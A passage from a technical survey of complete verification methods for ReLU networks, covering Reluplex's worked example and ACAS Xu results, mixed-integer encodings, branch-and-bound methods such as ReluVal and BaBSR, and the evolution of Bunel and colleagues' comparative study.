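| 0. Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is above −5 |
| 1. Pivot y with b, set y to −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | b is above 4 |
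| 2. Pivot b with a, set b to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −5 | Both ReLUs are wrong |
| 3. Pivot t with x2, set t to 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −5 | x2 is below −2 |
| 4. Pivot x2 with x1, set x2 to −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −5 | a should be 0 |
| 5. Pivot a with y, set a to 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | y is above −5 |
| 6. Pivot y with a, set y to −5 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −5 | a should be 0 |

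Step 3 repairs b by changing its input, and step 5 repairs a by changing its output. Step 6 then returns to the state after step 4. Since b is at its upper bound, y can reach −5 only if a is at least 1, but s = −4 requires a to be 0. Repairing the input of a instead would set s to 1 and t to −1, which would make b wrong. Restoring t to 4 would then return s to −4.

The pivot and the change of value both count towards the limit, so the count for a reaches five in the third round and Reluplex splits on a. If a is off, then a = 0 and y = −b, which is at least −4. If a is on, then s ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0, so b is off and y = −a, which is also at least −4. Neither branch allows y ≤ −5, so Reluplex proves the property after a single split.

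A false property can be easier to settle. For y > −3, Reluplex sets y to −3 by raising b to 3, then repairs b by setting t to 3. This takes x2 to −3, below its bound, and the next simplex step gives x1 = −1 and x2 = −2. Now s is −3 and a is 0, as the ReLU requires, so Reluplex has found a counterexample without any split, whereas Planet had to assign both phases first.

Katz and colleagues also illustrate their rules on a network with one input and two ReLUs, using a satisfiable query that needs no split. The equations they print compute the absolute value of the input, although they describe the output as always identical to the input. The two agree on [0, 1], the only range of inputs the query covers.

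### Tighter bounds and conflict analysis

During the search, Reluplex can deduce new bounds by applying interval arithmetic to the current equations. Because pivots have rearranged these equations, bounds on the output can also yield new bounds on neurons inside the network. When the new bounds determine the phase of a ReLU, Reluplex fixes that phase without a split.

In the example, this makes the split unnecessary. After step 2, one of the equations is a = −y − b. Since y ≤ −5 and b ≤ 4, a ≥ 1, so a is on. Then s ≥ 1 and t ≤ −1, so b is off and equals 0. With b = 0, the same equation gives a ≥ 5, which is above a's upper bound. The property is therefore true.

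Deriving bounds takes time, and ordinary simplex solvers do it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile because each ReLU phase it fixes can avoid a split. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through all the equations once every few thousand pivots. They often observed that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new bounds fixed the phases of all the others.

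A branch ends when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. *Conflict analysis* then determines which splits caused the contradiction. For example, if Reluplex has made eight nested splits and the contradiction already followed from the fifth, it can undo splits eight, seven and six together without trying their other halves. Planet's learned clauses serve a similar purpose.

Katz and colleagues describe another shortcut that leaves out some possible network inputs. If a ReLU's input can fall only slightly below 0, say no lower than −ε, the solver may assume that it is at least 0 and treat the ReLU as on. Any counterexample it finds this way is genuine. If it finds none, it has not proved the property, because a counterexample may lie among the inputs it left out.

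### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises on horizontal manoeuvres. Developers had focused on a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

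The system takes seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The last two take only nine and five values, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network, so each network has five inputs. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The lowest score marks the best advisory, which is easy to forget when reading the properties.

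Every network has six fully connected hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, or 300 in all. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) gives 300 per layer, which would make the networks six times as large.

### Results on ten properties

The table lists the ten properties using Katz and colleagues' numbering. The times are totals over all the networks that Reluplex settled, converted from seconds.

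| Property | Networks | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, clear of conflict scores at most 1500 | 45 | True for 41, timeout for 4 | 109.6 h |
| 2. In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the highest score | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23.0 h |
| 3. For an approaching intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 | True | 7.8 h |
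| 4. The same for an intruder directly ahead that moves away more slowly than the aircraft follows | 42 | True | 3.5 h |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | True | 5.4 h |
| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | True | 50.1 h |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
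| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left, the advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | False | 11.1 h |
| 9. For a nearby intruder after a weak right, the advisory is strong left | 1 | True | 27.7 h |
| 10. For a far-away intruder, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | True | 5.5 h |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this error, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. Property 2 turned out to be a poor specification. The networks' scores strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The developers judged this acceptable.

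The search trees were far smaller than the worst case. Each network has 300 ReLUs, but the maximum depth of nested splits ranged from 21 to 69 across properties, averaged where a property covered several networks. For property 1, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits on 41 networks, or roughly 37,000 per network. Time per network still varied widely, with property 4 averaging about five minutes and property 6 taking more than two days on one network.

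The verbal descriptions sound more general than the properties Reluplex proved. Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, but only for intruders at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) away from straight ahead and heading within 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) of exactly opposite. It also applies only to the network used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and no time is left until the loss of vertical separation. None of the properties covers whether an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. That depends on how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

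They also used one of the networks to test robustness at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. For each, they asked whether the best advisory stays the same when each component of the input changes by at most δ, for five values of δ between 0.01 and 0.1. Around one input, Reluplex found counterexamples at δ = 0.05 and above but proved that none exist at 0.025. Around another, it proved that none exist at any δ tested. A larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided, and the time for this proof grew from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1.

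### Comparison with general solvers

Before these experiments, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi. They chose two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and asked eight simple questions of the form "can this output be at least c?", with a limit of four hours each.

| Solver | Questions solved | Time for each solved question |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
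| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 34 min and 163 min |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 s |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. According to its logs, Gurobi answered quickly when it did not have to split cases and timed out whenever it did.

The answer to all eight questions in the comparison was yes, so they tested only how quickly a solver finds a suitable input. They did not test how quickly it proves that none exists, which is what a safety claim needs. Gurobi also had a weak encoding, which described the phases of every ReLU with the same very large constant instead of bounds computed for that ReLU. Until Gurobi fixes a ReLU's phase, such an encoding lets the ReLU's output take almost any value, so the linear program rules out very little.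 In Ehlers's vehicle-collision queries, Gurobi moved from slowest to fastest with Planet's bounds and linear constraints. The ACAS Xu results therefore show that Reluplex beat general solvers with a plain encoding, but not that a specialised simplex method is better than a general solver with good bounds.

### What Reluplex could not do

Reluplex had no rules for MaxPool units, although Katz and colleagues expected that similar ones would work. To run it on networks with such units, Bunel and colleagues replaced each maximum of two values by

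max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − l) + l,

where l is a lower bound on q. The second ReLU is always on, so only the first can be undecided. A unit with k inputs becomes k − 1 such maxima. The 48 MaxPool units in Ehlers's digit-recognition network, with 16 inputs each, would therefore add 720 ReLUs that might need a split, compared with the 18 ReLUs the network already has. More recently, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) has built a framework for convolutional networks on the algorithm.

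Speed limited Reluplex even on networks without MaxPool units. Bunel and colleagues report that in the later shared test, it settled 79.26% of the ACAS Xu properties within two hours each. Checking robustness across all inputs at once was harder still. Katz and colleagues tried this by placing two copies of a network side by side, giving them inputs that differ by at most δ, and asking whether their outputs could differ by more than ε. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they succeeded only on small networks.

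The most serious gap in Reluplex's guarantee is that the soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses double-precision numbers. It does so because a large network can require millions of pivots and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every pivot divides by a coefficient and can introduce rounding errors. These errors can make Reluplex, like Planet, discard a branch that contains a counterexample.

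After every 5,000 pivots, the program measured the error by inserting the current values into the original equations. If the total discrepancy exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the current equations from the original ones with a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed at most two such restorations. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness, so the "true" verdicts in the table above are strong evidence but not strict proofs. Even exact arithmetic in the verifier would not fully guarantee the behavior of the deployed network. Urban and Miné point out that complete methods typically reason about networks that compute with real numbers, while the network on board an aircraft rounds its results.

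### Marabou

According to Urban and Miné, Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a reimplementation with its own simplex solver and support for MaxPool units, and it settled every ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour on four cores. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, report that DeepSoI has replaced the repair procedure as the default. DeepSoI minimises the total violation of all the ReLUs over a linear relaxation instead of repairing them one by one. Marabou also recomputes the neurons' bounds at each new search state and can produce proof certificates. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends the most recent version with a lookahead method for choosing the next ReLU to split, and compares it with two of Marabou's existing rules.

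## Integer programming and branch and bound as a common framework

Gurobi succeeded on Ehlers's vehicle-collision queries once it had Planet's linear constraints. This suggests that, instead of writing a specialised search, one could express the whole verification problem as a *mixed-integer linear program* (MIP) and leave the search to a general solver. A MIP is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX handle MIPs by branch and bound, a scheme that also describes most of what Reluplex and Planet do.

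### One binary variable per ReLU

Let c be the weighted sum of an undecided ReLU, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let d be its output. The encoding adds a variable δ, which is 0 if the ReLU is off and 1 if it is on, and four inequalities:

d ≥ 0

d ≥ c

d ≤ uδ

d ≤ c − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force d to be 0, and the second then requires c ≤ 0. The fourth becomes d ≤ c − l, which always holds here because d = 0 and c ≥ l. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force d = c, the first then requires c ≥ 0, and the third becomes d ≤ u. Each value of δ therefore reproduces one phase of the ReLU exactly. If the bounds on c already determine the phase, the ReLU needs no δ.

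Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake use this encoding and prove it correct in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). Bunel and colleagues adopt it, but in the worked example in their 2020 article they print the second inequality as d ≤ c. Together with d ≥ 0, this would exclude every input for which c is negative, so a verifier that used it could miss counterexamples.

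A MaxPool unit gets one binary variable for each input ci, and exactly one of them must equal 1. The constraints are d ≥ ci and

d ≤ ci + (1 − δi)(Ui − li),

where Ui is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. An input can be left out altogether if its upper bound is no higher than the largest lower bound, since it can never exceed the maximum.

### Separate bounds or one large constant

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, write the same four inequalities but replace both u and −l with a single constant M, which they use for the whole network and require only to be "sufficiently large". Their binary variable is also reversed, so 1 means off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, use interval arithmetic to choose a separate M for each neuron, at least as large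 as both u and −l. Tjeng and colleagues and Bunel and colleagues attribute the per-neuron constant to both papers, although Lomuscio and Maganti define only one M for the whole network.

All three versions have the same solutions as long as δ is 0 or 1. They differ when the solver computes a bound, because it then lets δ take any value from 0 to 1. With separate bounds, the constraints on d from above become

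d ≤ min(uδ, c − l(1 − δ)).

The first expression rises with δ and the second falls, so d can be largest where they are equal, at δ = (c − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l),

which is the sloping upper side of Planet's triangle. Dropping the whole-number requirement therefore recovers the triangle relaxation exactly, as Bunel and colleagues prove. With M in both places, the same calculation gives only d ≤ (c + M)/2.

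For a ReLU with range [−1, 9] and input c = 0, the true output is 0. The relaxation allows an output of up to 0.9 with separate bounds, 4.5 with a constant of 9 for this neuron, and 500 with a constant of 1,000 for the whole network. In the example with two ReLUs, both ranges are [−4, 4], so a constant of 4 per neuron is as tight as separate bounds. But M = 100 gives a + b ≤ 100, and the relaxation can only show that y is at least −100. The solver then has to branch to prove a property that the triangle relaxation proves without branching. Katz and colleagues used a weak encoding of this kind for Gurobi when they compared it with Reluplex.

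A large M also magnifies rounding errors, because solvers accept values for binary variables that are only very close to 0 or 1. If a solver treats δ = 0.00001 as 0, then M = 1,000,000 lets a ReLU that is supposedly off output 10. Lomuscio and Maganti had a different concern, that rounding might hide a reachable output. They allowed small discrepancies between the layers, had Gurobi minimise the total discrepancy, and accepted solutions with a total of up to 10⁻⁴. This reduces the risk of missing a counterexample but makes false alarms more likely.

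### Exact robustness on MNIST

The quality of the encoding depends on the bounds l and u, and computing them can take longer than the search. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for neurons whose phase it leaves undecided. They never need a linear program for the first layer, because the inputs vary independently, which makes interval arithmetic exact. They also compute the bounds only for images within the allowed distance of the given image, and drop any label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another.

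Tjeng and colleagues mainly tested their method by computing the *adversarial error*, the share of test images for which some permitted change makes the network's answer wrong. The network was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier work had only bounded the error. A strong gradient-based attack had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the images, and the best proven upper bound was 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each image had an adversarial example and found an error of 4.38%. This took 3.5 seconds per image on average, or about ten hours for the full test set on eight processor cores.

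They then removed one improvement at a time:

| Version | Computing bounds | Search | Images that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All improvements | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start, without interval arithmetic | 7.7 s | 0.11 s | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images, computed once | 1.5 s | 56 s | 0.47% |
| One constant per neuron instead of l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 3% |

The third row excludes an initial hour spent computing the reusable bounds. The last row shows how much the separate bounds matter, but most of the added time goes into computing bounds before the search begins. The last row also uses the milder version of the large constant, so a single M for the whole network might do worse.

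The networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested were the largest that any complete verifier had handled at the time. One classifier of small colour photographs had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images, although the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered images. GPU-based tools have since surpassed these results. Tjeng and colleagues also report that their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a network, but they took Reluplex's times from another paper.

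The total number of ReLUs was a poor guide to difficulty. A network with 48,064 ReLUs took 46 seconds per image to verify, while one with 500 took 312 seconds, although both had around 300 undecided ReLUs on average. In the larger network, the bounds eliminated almost seven of the nine wrong labels before the search, and in the smaller one they eliminated none. The training method also affected difficulty. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, train networks to have a good provable bound. The classifier with 4,804 ReLUs was trained with their method and had 121 undecided ReLUs on average. The same architecture trained on adversarial examples had 546 and took almost 40 times as long to verify.

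### The branch-and-bound algorithm

A MIP solver treats the network as a list of inequalities. To see what a specialised method can add, Bunel and colleagues write verification as a search for the minimum of the canonical output, a single number that is positive for every input if the property holds. The algorithm divides the problem into parts and computes an upper and a lower bound on the minimum output in each part. The upper bound is the output at an actual input in the part, and the lower bound comes from a relaxation.

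```
best ← +∞
open ← [(−∞, whole problem)]
while open is not empty
      and best − (smallest lower bound in open) > ε:
    take a part out of open            (choice 1: which part)
    split it into smaller parts        (choice 2: how to split)
    for each smaller part:
        compute upper and lower        (choice 3: how to bound)
        if upper < best:
            best ← upper
            drop parts in open with lower bound ≥ best
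        if lower < best:
            add (lower, smaller part) to open
return best
```

Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so the verifier can start with best = 0, discard every part with a positive lower bound, and stop as soon as an upper bound is negative, because the input that gives that bound is a counterexample. For a strict property, the verifier must also keep parts with a lower bound of exactly 0, which the pseudocode would discard.

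The first choice matters mainly when the property is false, because if it is true, the algorithm has to eliminate every part whatever the order. Bunel and colleagues choose the part with the smallest lower bound, where a counterexample seems most likely.

If the algorithm splits on ReLU phases, it must finish, because the linear program is exact once every phase is fixed. If it splits the input region instead, the relaxation error shrinks with the region, so the algorithm finishes whenever the true minimum is nonzero. If the minimum is exactly zero, the algorithm may run forever, because the lower bounds can approach zero without reaching it.

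### Reluplex, Planet and ReluVal as special cases

Bunel and colleagues describe three earlier tools in these terms. The third is ReluVal, introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018).

| | Reluplex | Planet | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next part | No stated priority | Order of the SAT solver | No stated priority |
| Split | A ReLU that needed too many repairs | A phase chosen by the SAT solver | The input with the largest estimated influence, in half |
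| Lower bound | d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u | Triangle relaxation | Symbolic intervals |
| Search for a counterexample | Repair of violated ReLUs | None until all phases are fixed | Test of the midpoint |

A *symbolic interval* bounds a neuron by two linear functions of the network's inputs instead of two numbers. The ReluVal paper gives an example with inputs p in [4, 6] and q in [1, 5] and output ReLU(2p + 3q) − ReLU(p + q). Interval arithmetic bounds the first ReLU by [11, 27] and the second by [5, 11], so it bounds the output by [0, 22]. The upper bound of 22 is too high because the first ReLU reaches 27 only at p = 6 and q = 5, where the second is 11, not 5. Both ReLUs always have positive inputs, so ReluVal keeps their linear expressions, subtracts them to get p + 2q, and obtains the exact range [6, 16], which proves that the output stays below 20.

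Much of this advantage disappears at an undecided ReLU. ReluVal replaces the lower function with 0 and, if the upper function can be negative, replaces the upper function with its largest value. It does this at both ReLUs in the two-ReLU network, so the output range is [−8, 0], the same as with interval arithmetic. ReluVal then has to split the input region, so it bounds the gradient of the output with respect to each input, multiplies the largest absolute value by the input's width, and halves the range of the input with the highest product. If the gradient with respect to an input never changes sign in a region, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's range.

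ReluVal also rounds every bound outwards so that rounding errors cannot shrink an interval. The paper reports that two ACAS Xu networks have no counterexamples to property 2, although Reluplex had returned counterexamples for both.

The table leaves out conflict analysis, which Reluplex and Planet both use. In the pseudocode, eliminating one part does not help eliminate the others, whereas a clause Planet learns can rule out combinations of phases throughout the search.

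### The objection that Reluplex is local search

One reviewer of the 2018 conference paper by Bunel and colleagues doubted that Reluplex belongs in this framework. Reluplex always has a value for every variable and changes these values to satisfy more constraints. The reviewer pointed out that local search works this way, and that specialists in discrete optimisation class local search solvers separately from branch-and-bound solvers.

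Reluplex's repair steps fit the description of local search. Without splits, they can cycle forever, as in the example with two ReLUs. Local search alone can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. To prove a property, Reluplex uses the simplex method to show that the linear constraints of each branch have no solution, and splits to ensure that the branches cover every case. These steps correspond to bounding and splitting in the branch-and-bound framework. The repairs supply the upper bound, which could come from any method of finding good inputs.

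The framework therefore explains why a Reluplex proof is valid, but it explains less about what determines Reluplex's running time. The procedure of Katz and colleagues uses the number of repairs to choose which ReLU to split, so the search for a counterexample directs the splitting, whereas the pseudocode presents the search and the splitting as independent.

The same reviewer said that branch and bound is standard in discrete optimisation and that applying it to verification was the novel part. The framework is useful in practice because it lets researchers change one choice while keeping the others the same.

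### Recomputing the bounds after a split

Where Planet keeps its original triangles throughout the search, Bunel and colleagues rebuild the relaxation for every new part. The example shows the effect most clearly with Reluplex's weaker constraints. (Reluplex itself tightens bounds during the search, so the following is not a record of an actual run.)

Splitting once on whether unit a is on or off proves y > −5 if the solver recomputes the bounds in each part. When a is on, s = x1 + x2 is at least 0 and unit b must be off. The recomputed bounds give y ≥ −4 in both parts.

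With stale bounds, the part with a on remains open. The solver still uses 4 as the upper bound on b, so it allows a = b = 4 and y = −8. It has to split on b as well, which gives the proof three parts instead of two. If b is off, y = −s ≥ −4. If b is on, s and y must both be 0.

Stale bounds do even more harm when the algorithm splits the inputs. The constraints a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 4 still allow a and b to reach 4 however small the box becomes, so the lower bound stays at −8 and the algorithm never finishes. If the algorithm recomputes the bounds for each box, it needs four boxes. Halving the range of x1 leaves s in [−2, 4] or [−4, 2], which gives y ≥ −6. Halving the range of x2 in each box then gives y ≥ −4 everywhere.

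However, recomputing the ranges takes a lot of computation. At two linear programs per neuron, an ACAS Xu network may need 600 for each part. The gain also depends on the kind of split. A narrower input box directly narrows the ranges in every layer, while fixing a ReLU may do little for the layers before it.

### BaB and reluBaB

The two simplest new methods differ only in how they split. *BaB* halves the input box along its longest side. *reluBaB* splits on the first undecided ReLU in the earliest layer that has one. Both recompute all ranges with linear programs, use the triangle relaxation for the lower bound, and look for counterexamples by sampling random inputs.

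Neither rule accounts for how a split affects the output. The longest side may belong to an input that has little influence on it, and the first undecided ReLU may have a tiny weight in the next layer. Ideally, one would try every split, compute the resulting lower bounds, and keep the best split. Doing this with linear programs would take far too long, so the next two methods use a faster estimate.

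### The fast dual bound

Wong and Kolter found a way to bound the output without a linear-program solver. Every linear program that minimises a quantity has a *dual*, a second program that maximises one, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the first program's minimum. For the triangle relaxation, one backward pass through the network produces a feasible dual solution.

The pass works by substitution. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last ReLUs and replaces each undecided ReLU output d by a linear function of its weighted sum c:

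- If d has a negative weight, a large d lowers the output. The method uses the upper side of the triangle, d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).
- If d has a positive weight, a small d lowers the output. The method uses a line through the origin with the same slope, d ≥ uc/(u − l).

An off ReLU is replaced by 0, and an on ReLU by its weighted input sum c. Each c is a linear function of the previous layer, so the method can repeat the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. To find the minimum over a box, it then sets each input to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if its coefficient is negative.

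In the example, a and b have weight −1, so

y ≥ −(s + 4)/2 − (4 − s)/2 = −4.

One pass thus gives the exact minimum. For an output equal to a, however, one pass gives a ≥ s/2 ≥ −2, although a is never negative. The linear program would give 0 because it also includes d ≥ 0. The method could use any slope from 0 to 1 for this lower line, and 0 would have been best here, but Wong and Kolter fix the slope in advance to keep the computation fast.

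The ranges l and u come from the same procedure, applied layer by layer. The formula in the 2020 article by Bunel and colleagues contains errors, so an implementation should follow Wong and Kolter's version.

### BaBSB and BaBSR

*BaBSB* uses the fast bound to choose which input to split. For every input, it halves the range and computes the fast bound for both halves. It then splits the input for which the lower of the two bounds is highest. Because the fast bound only ranks the candidates, a loose bound cannot make the verdict wrong. After the split, BaBSB computes the actual lower bounds with linear programs, as BaB does.

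*BaBSR* applies the same idea to ReLUs. Two backward passes for each of several hundred candidates would be slow, so it estimates all the improvements from a single pass. Let v be the weight of a ReLU in that pass with its sign reversed, so that v is positive if a larger ReLU output lowers the network's output. Let β be the ReLU's bias and r = u/(u − l). The score is

|min(rvβ, (r − 1)vβ) − rl·max(v, 0)|.

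The first term estimates how the contribution of the bias changes once the phase is known. The second term contains −rl, the height of the triangle at c = 0, which is the largest error the relaxation can make for this ReLU. BaBSR splits on the ReLU with the highest score, which tends to have a wide range on both sides of zero and a strong influence on the output.

In the example, both biases are 0 and v = 1, so each ReLU scores 2. With the range [−1, 4] instead, a ReLU would score 0.8. Yet no split can improve the example's bound, since −4 is already exact. The score measures the error the relaxation could make at c = 0, whether or not that error affects the minimum. It also leaves out a split's effect on other neurons, even though fixing neuron a as on settles b as well.

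BaBSR makes two exceptions where Bunel and colleagues found the score unreliable. It avoids the convolutional layer with the most zero weights until the scores elsewhere are small. When all scores are close to zero, it chooses at random, favoring the other layers.

To save time, BaBSR updates each range after a split with interval arithmetic or the fast bound, whichever is tighter, instead of with linear programs. It then solves one linear program for the whole part and runs the network on the input from that solution, which may be a counterexample. The looser ranges lead to more splits, but each split takes much less time. A variant, BaBSRL, uses linear programs for the ranges of one layer only.

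### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

Input splitting works best when there are few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, so BaBSB can compare every possible split by computing ten fast bounds, two per input. Each split tightens the bounds in every layer and never produces an empty subproblem, as splitting on a ReLU can.

ReluVal's results on ACAS Xu support this. It was faster than Reluplex on all ten of Katz and colleagues' properties, and it settled property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The speedup ranged from almost none on property 2 to about 4,700 times on property 6. Parallel processing may account for some of the speedup, since ReluVal ran on a 16-core server and can check separate boxes at the same time.

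The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. According to the ReluVal paper, dividing every input range into N pieces reduces the error bound by a factor of N. Its formula combines only the N boxes along the diagonal, but covering the whole region with d inputs takes N^d boxes. Halving every range therefore takes 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 10^236 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. A good choice of splits avoids most of these boxes, but halving one pixel's range usually changes very little. Choosing a split also becomes slow, because BaBSB would need to compute 1,568 fast bounds each time.

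On an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust to changes of up to 1 per pixel, presumably out of 255 grey levels. For changes of up to 2, it proved 721, and the number fell quickly towards zero for larger changes. ReluVal works by repeatedly halving input ranges. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that this becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. The paper therefore introduced a successor, Neurify, which splits on ReLUs instead.

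For images, there are often fewer undecided ReLUs to split on than pixels. In the MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified, an average of 121 ReLUs were undecided around each picture, compared with 784 pixels. Fixing an undecided ReLU removes its relaxation error, while halving a pixel's range reduces many errors by a small amount. The advantage of ReLU splitting shrinks as larger permitted changes leave more ReLUs undecided. Tjeng and colleagues also suggest combining the two kinds of split by halving an input range when this settles many ReLUs, then giving each half to the MIP solver.

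ReLU splitting and the mixed-integer encoding both need units with a finite number of linear pieces, but Bunel and colleagues point out that branch and bound itself does not. It can split the inputs of any network, including one with sigmoid or tanh units, provided that some method can bound the output over a box of inputs.

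## The first comparative study and its revisions

Ehlers had compared a new tool with general-purpose solvers, and Katz and colleagues had done the same with another, but each used their own queries. Their results could not show which tool was faster, or whether either was better than a mixed-integer encoding with good bounds. Bunel and colleagues ran all three methods on the same queries. They published three versions of the study from 2017 to 2020, and the methods, the data and some of the claims changed between versions.

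### From a comparison to a framework

The first version, dated 1 November 2017, was titled *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification: A Comparative Study*. Its code, oval-group's *PLNN-verification*, runs Reluplex, Planet, a mixed-integer encoding and a branch-and-bound solver. It covers Ehlers's vehicle-collision queries, the ACAS Xu queries and a synthetic set called TwinStream.

In May 2018, Bunel and colleagues renamed the work *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* and made the branch-and-bound framework its main contribution. They now also used the comparison to find out which parts of the existing tools were worth combining. The 11 May abstract mentions new methods but does not quantify their advantage. In the NeurIPS version, published that December, Bunel and colleagues claim a speedup of two orders of magnitude. A new data set, PCAMNIST, had replaced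 TwinStream.

The journal article of 2020 brought TwinStream back, added two convolutional networks, and introduced BaBSR and BaBSRL, which split on ReLUs.

A less visible change affected correctness. The 2017 code treats the mixed-integer query as a feasibility problem, so the solver may stop at any solution whose output is at most zero. In the published versions, the solver minimises the output and stops once it finds a negative value. The reason for the change appears in an exchange with a reviewer, described below.

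### Was it the first comparison?

Bunel and colleagues (2018) claim to provide the first experimental comparison of verification methods. However, Pulina and Tacchella had already published an extensive evaluation of SMT solvers in *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks* (2012). Their test problems came from multi-layer perceptrons, which are fully connected feed-forward networks, and they presented these problems as an outstanding challenge for the solvers. Bunel and colleagues cite the method that Pulina and Tacchella proposed in 2010, but not the 2012 evaluation.

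The two studies compare different things. Before Planet and Reluplex existed, Pulina and Tacchella asked which general-purpose solver best handles formulas derived from networks. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) describes their work as mostly concerned with shallow networks, and much of the later research as an effort to scale such techniques to deep ones.

The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Bunel and colleagues seem to have been the first to compare the specialised tools for piecewise-linear networks with each other. In 2020, they described their comparison as "thorough" and no longer called it the first.

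### Queries and scoring

The 2018 study used 715 queries in three sets.

| Data set | Queries | Networks | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision | 500 | 6 inputs, 40 linear units feeding MaxPool units, 19 hidden ReLUs | Accuracy close to the decision boundary |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 5 inputs, 6 layers of 50 ReLUs | Performance on deeper networks |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 5 to 784 inputs, 2 to 7 layers, 10 to 100 ReLUs per layer | Effect of size and margin |

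Reviewer 1 of the 2018 paper by Bunel and colleagues asked why PCAMNIST was needed. In the published version, Bunel and colleagues explain that the existing data sets do not allow one feature of a network to be varied while the rest are held fixed. PCAMNIST is built from the MNIST digits. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data with fewer numbers, reduces each picture to *k* features, and a network learns to tell odd digits from even ones. The property to be verified is that the score for "odd" never exceeds the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. By changing that amount, the experimenter controls whether the property is true or false, and by what margin.

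The base case has 10 inputs, 4 layers of 25 ReLUs and a property that is true with a margin of 1,000. Each of the other queries changes one of these values. The values Bunel and colleagues print yield 26 different queries, one fewer than the stated 27. These queries involve only 15 trained networks, because changing the margin changes only the property.

Every tool ran on one core of an Intel i7-5930K processor, with a limit of two hours and 20 GB of memory per query. A tool that declared a property false had to return an input that violated it. If the input did not violate the property, Bunel and colleagues counted the query as unsolved, even when the property was false.

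The study compared seven methods: Planet, Reluplex, BaB, BaBSB, reluBaB, BlackBox and MIPplanet. BlackBox passes the network's equations unchanged to Gurobi, which finds its own relaxation. MIPplanet uses the mixed-integer encoding, with neuron ranges computed from Planet's relaxation.

### Results on the collision and ACAS Xu queries

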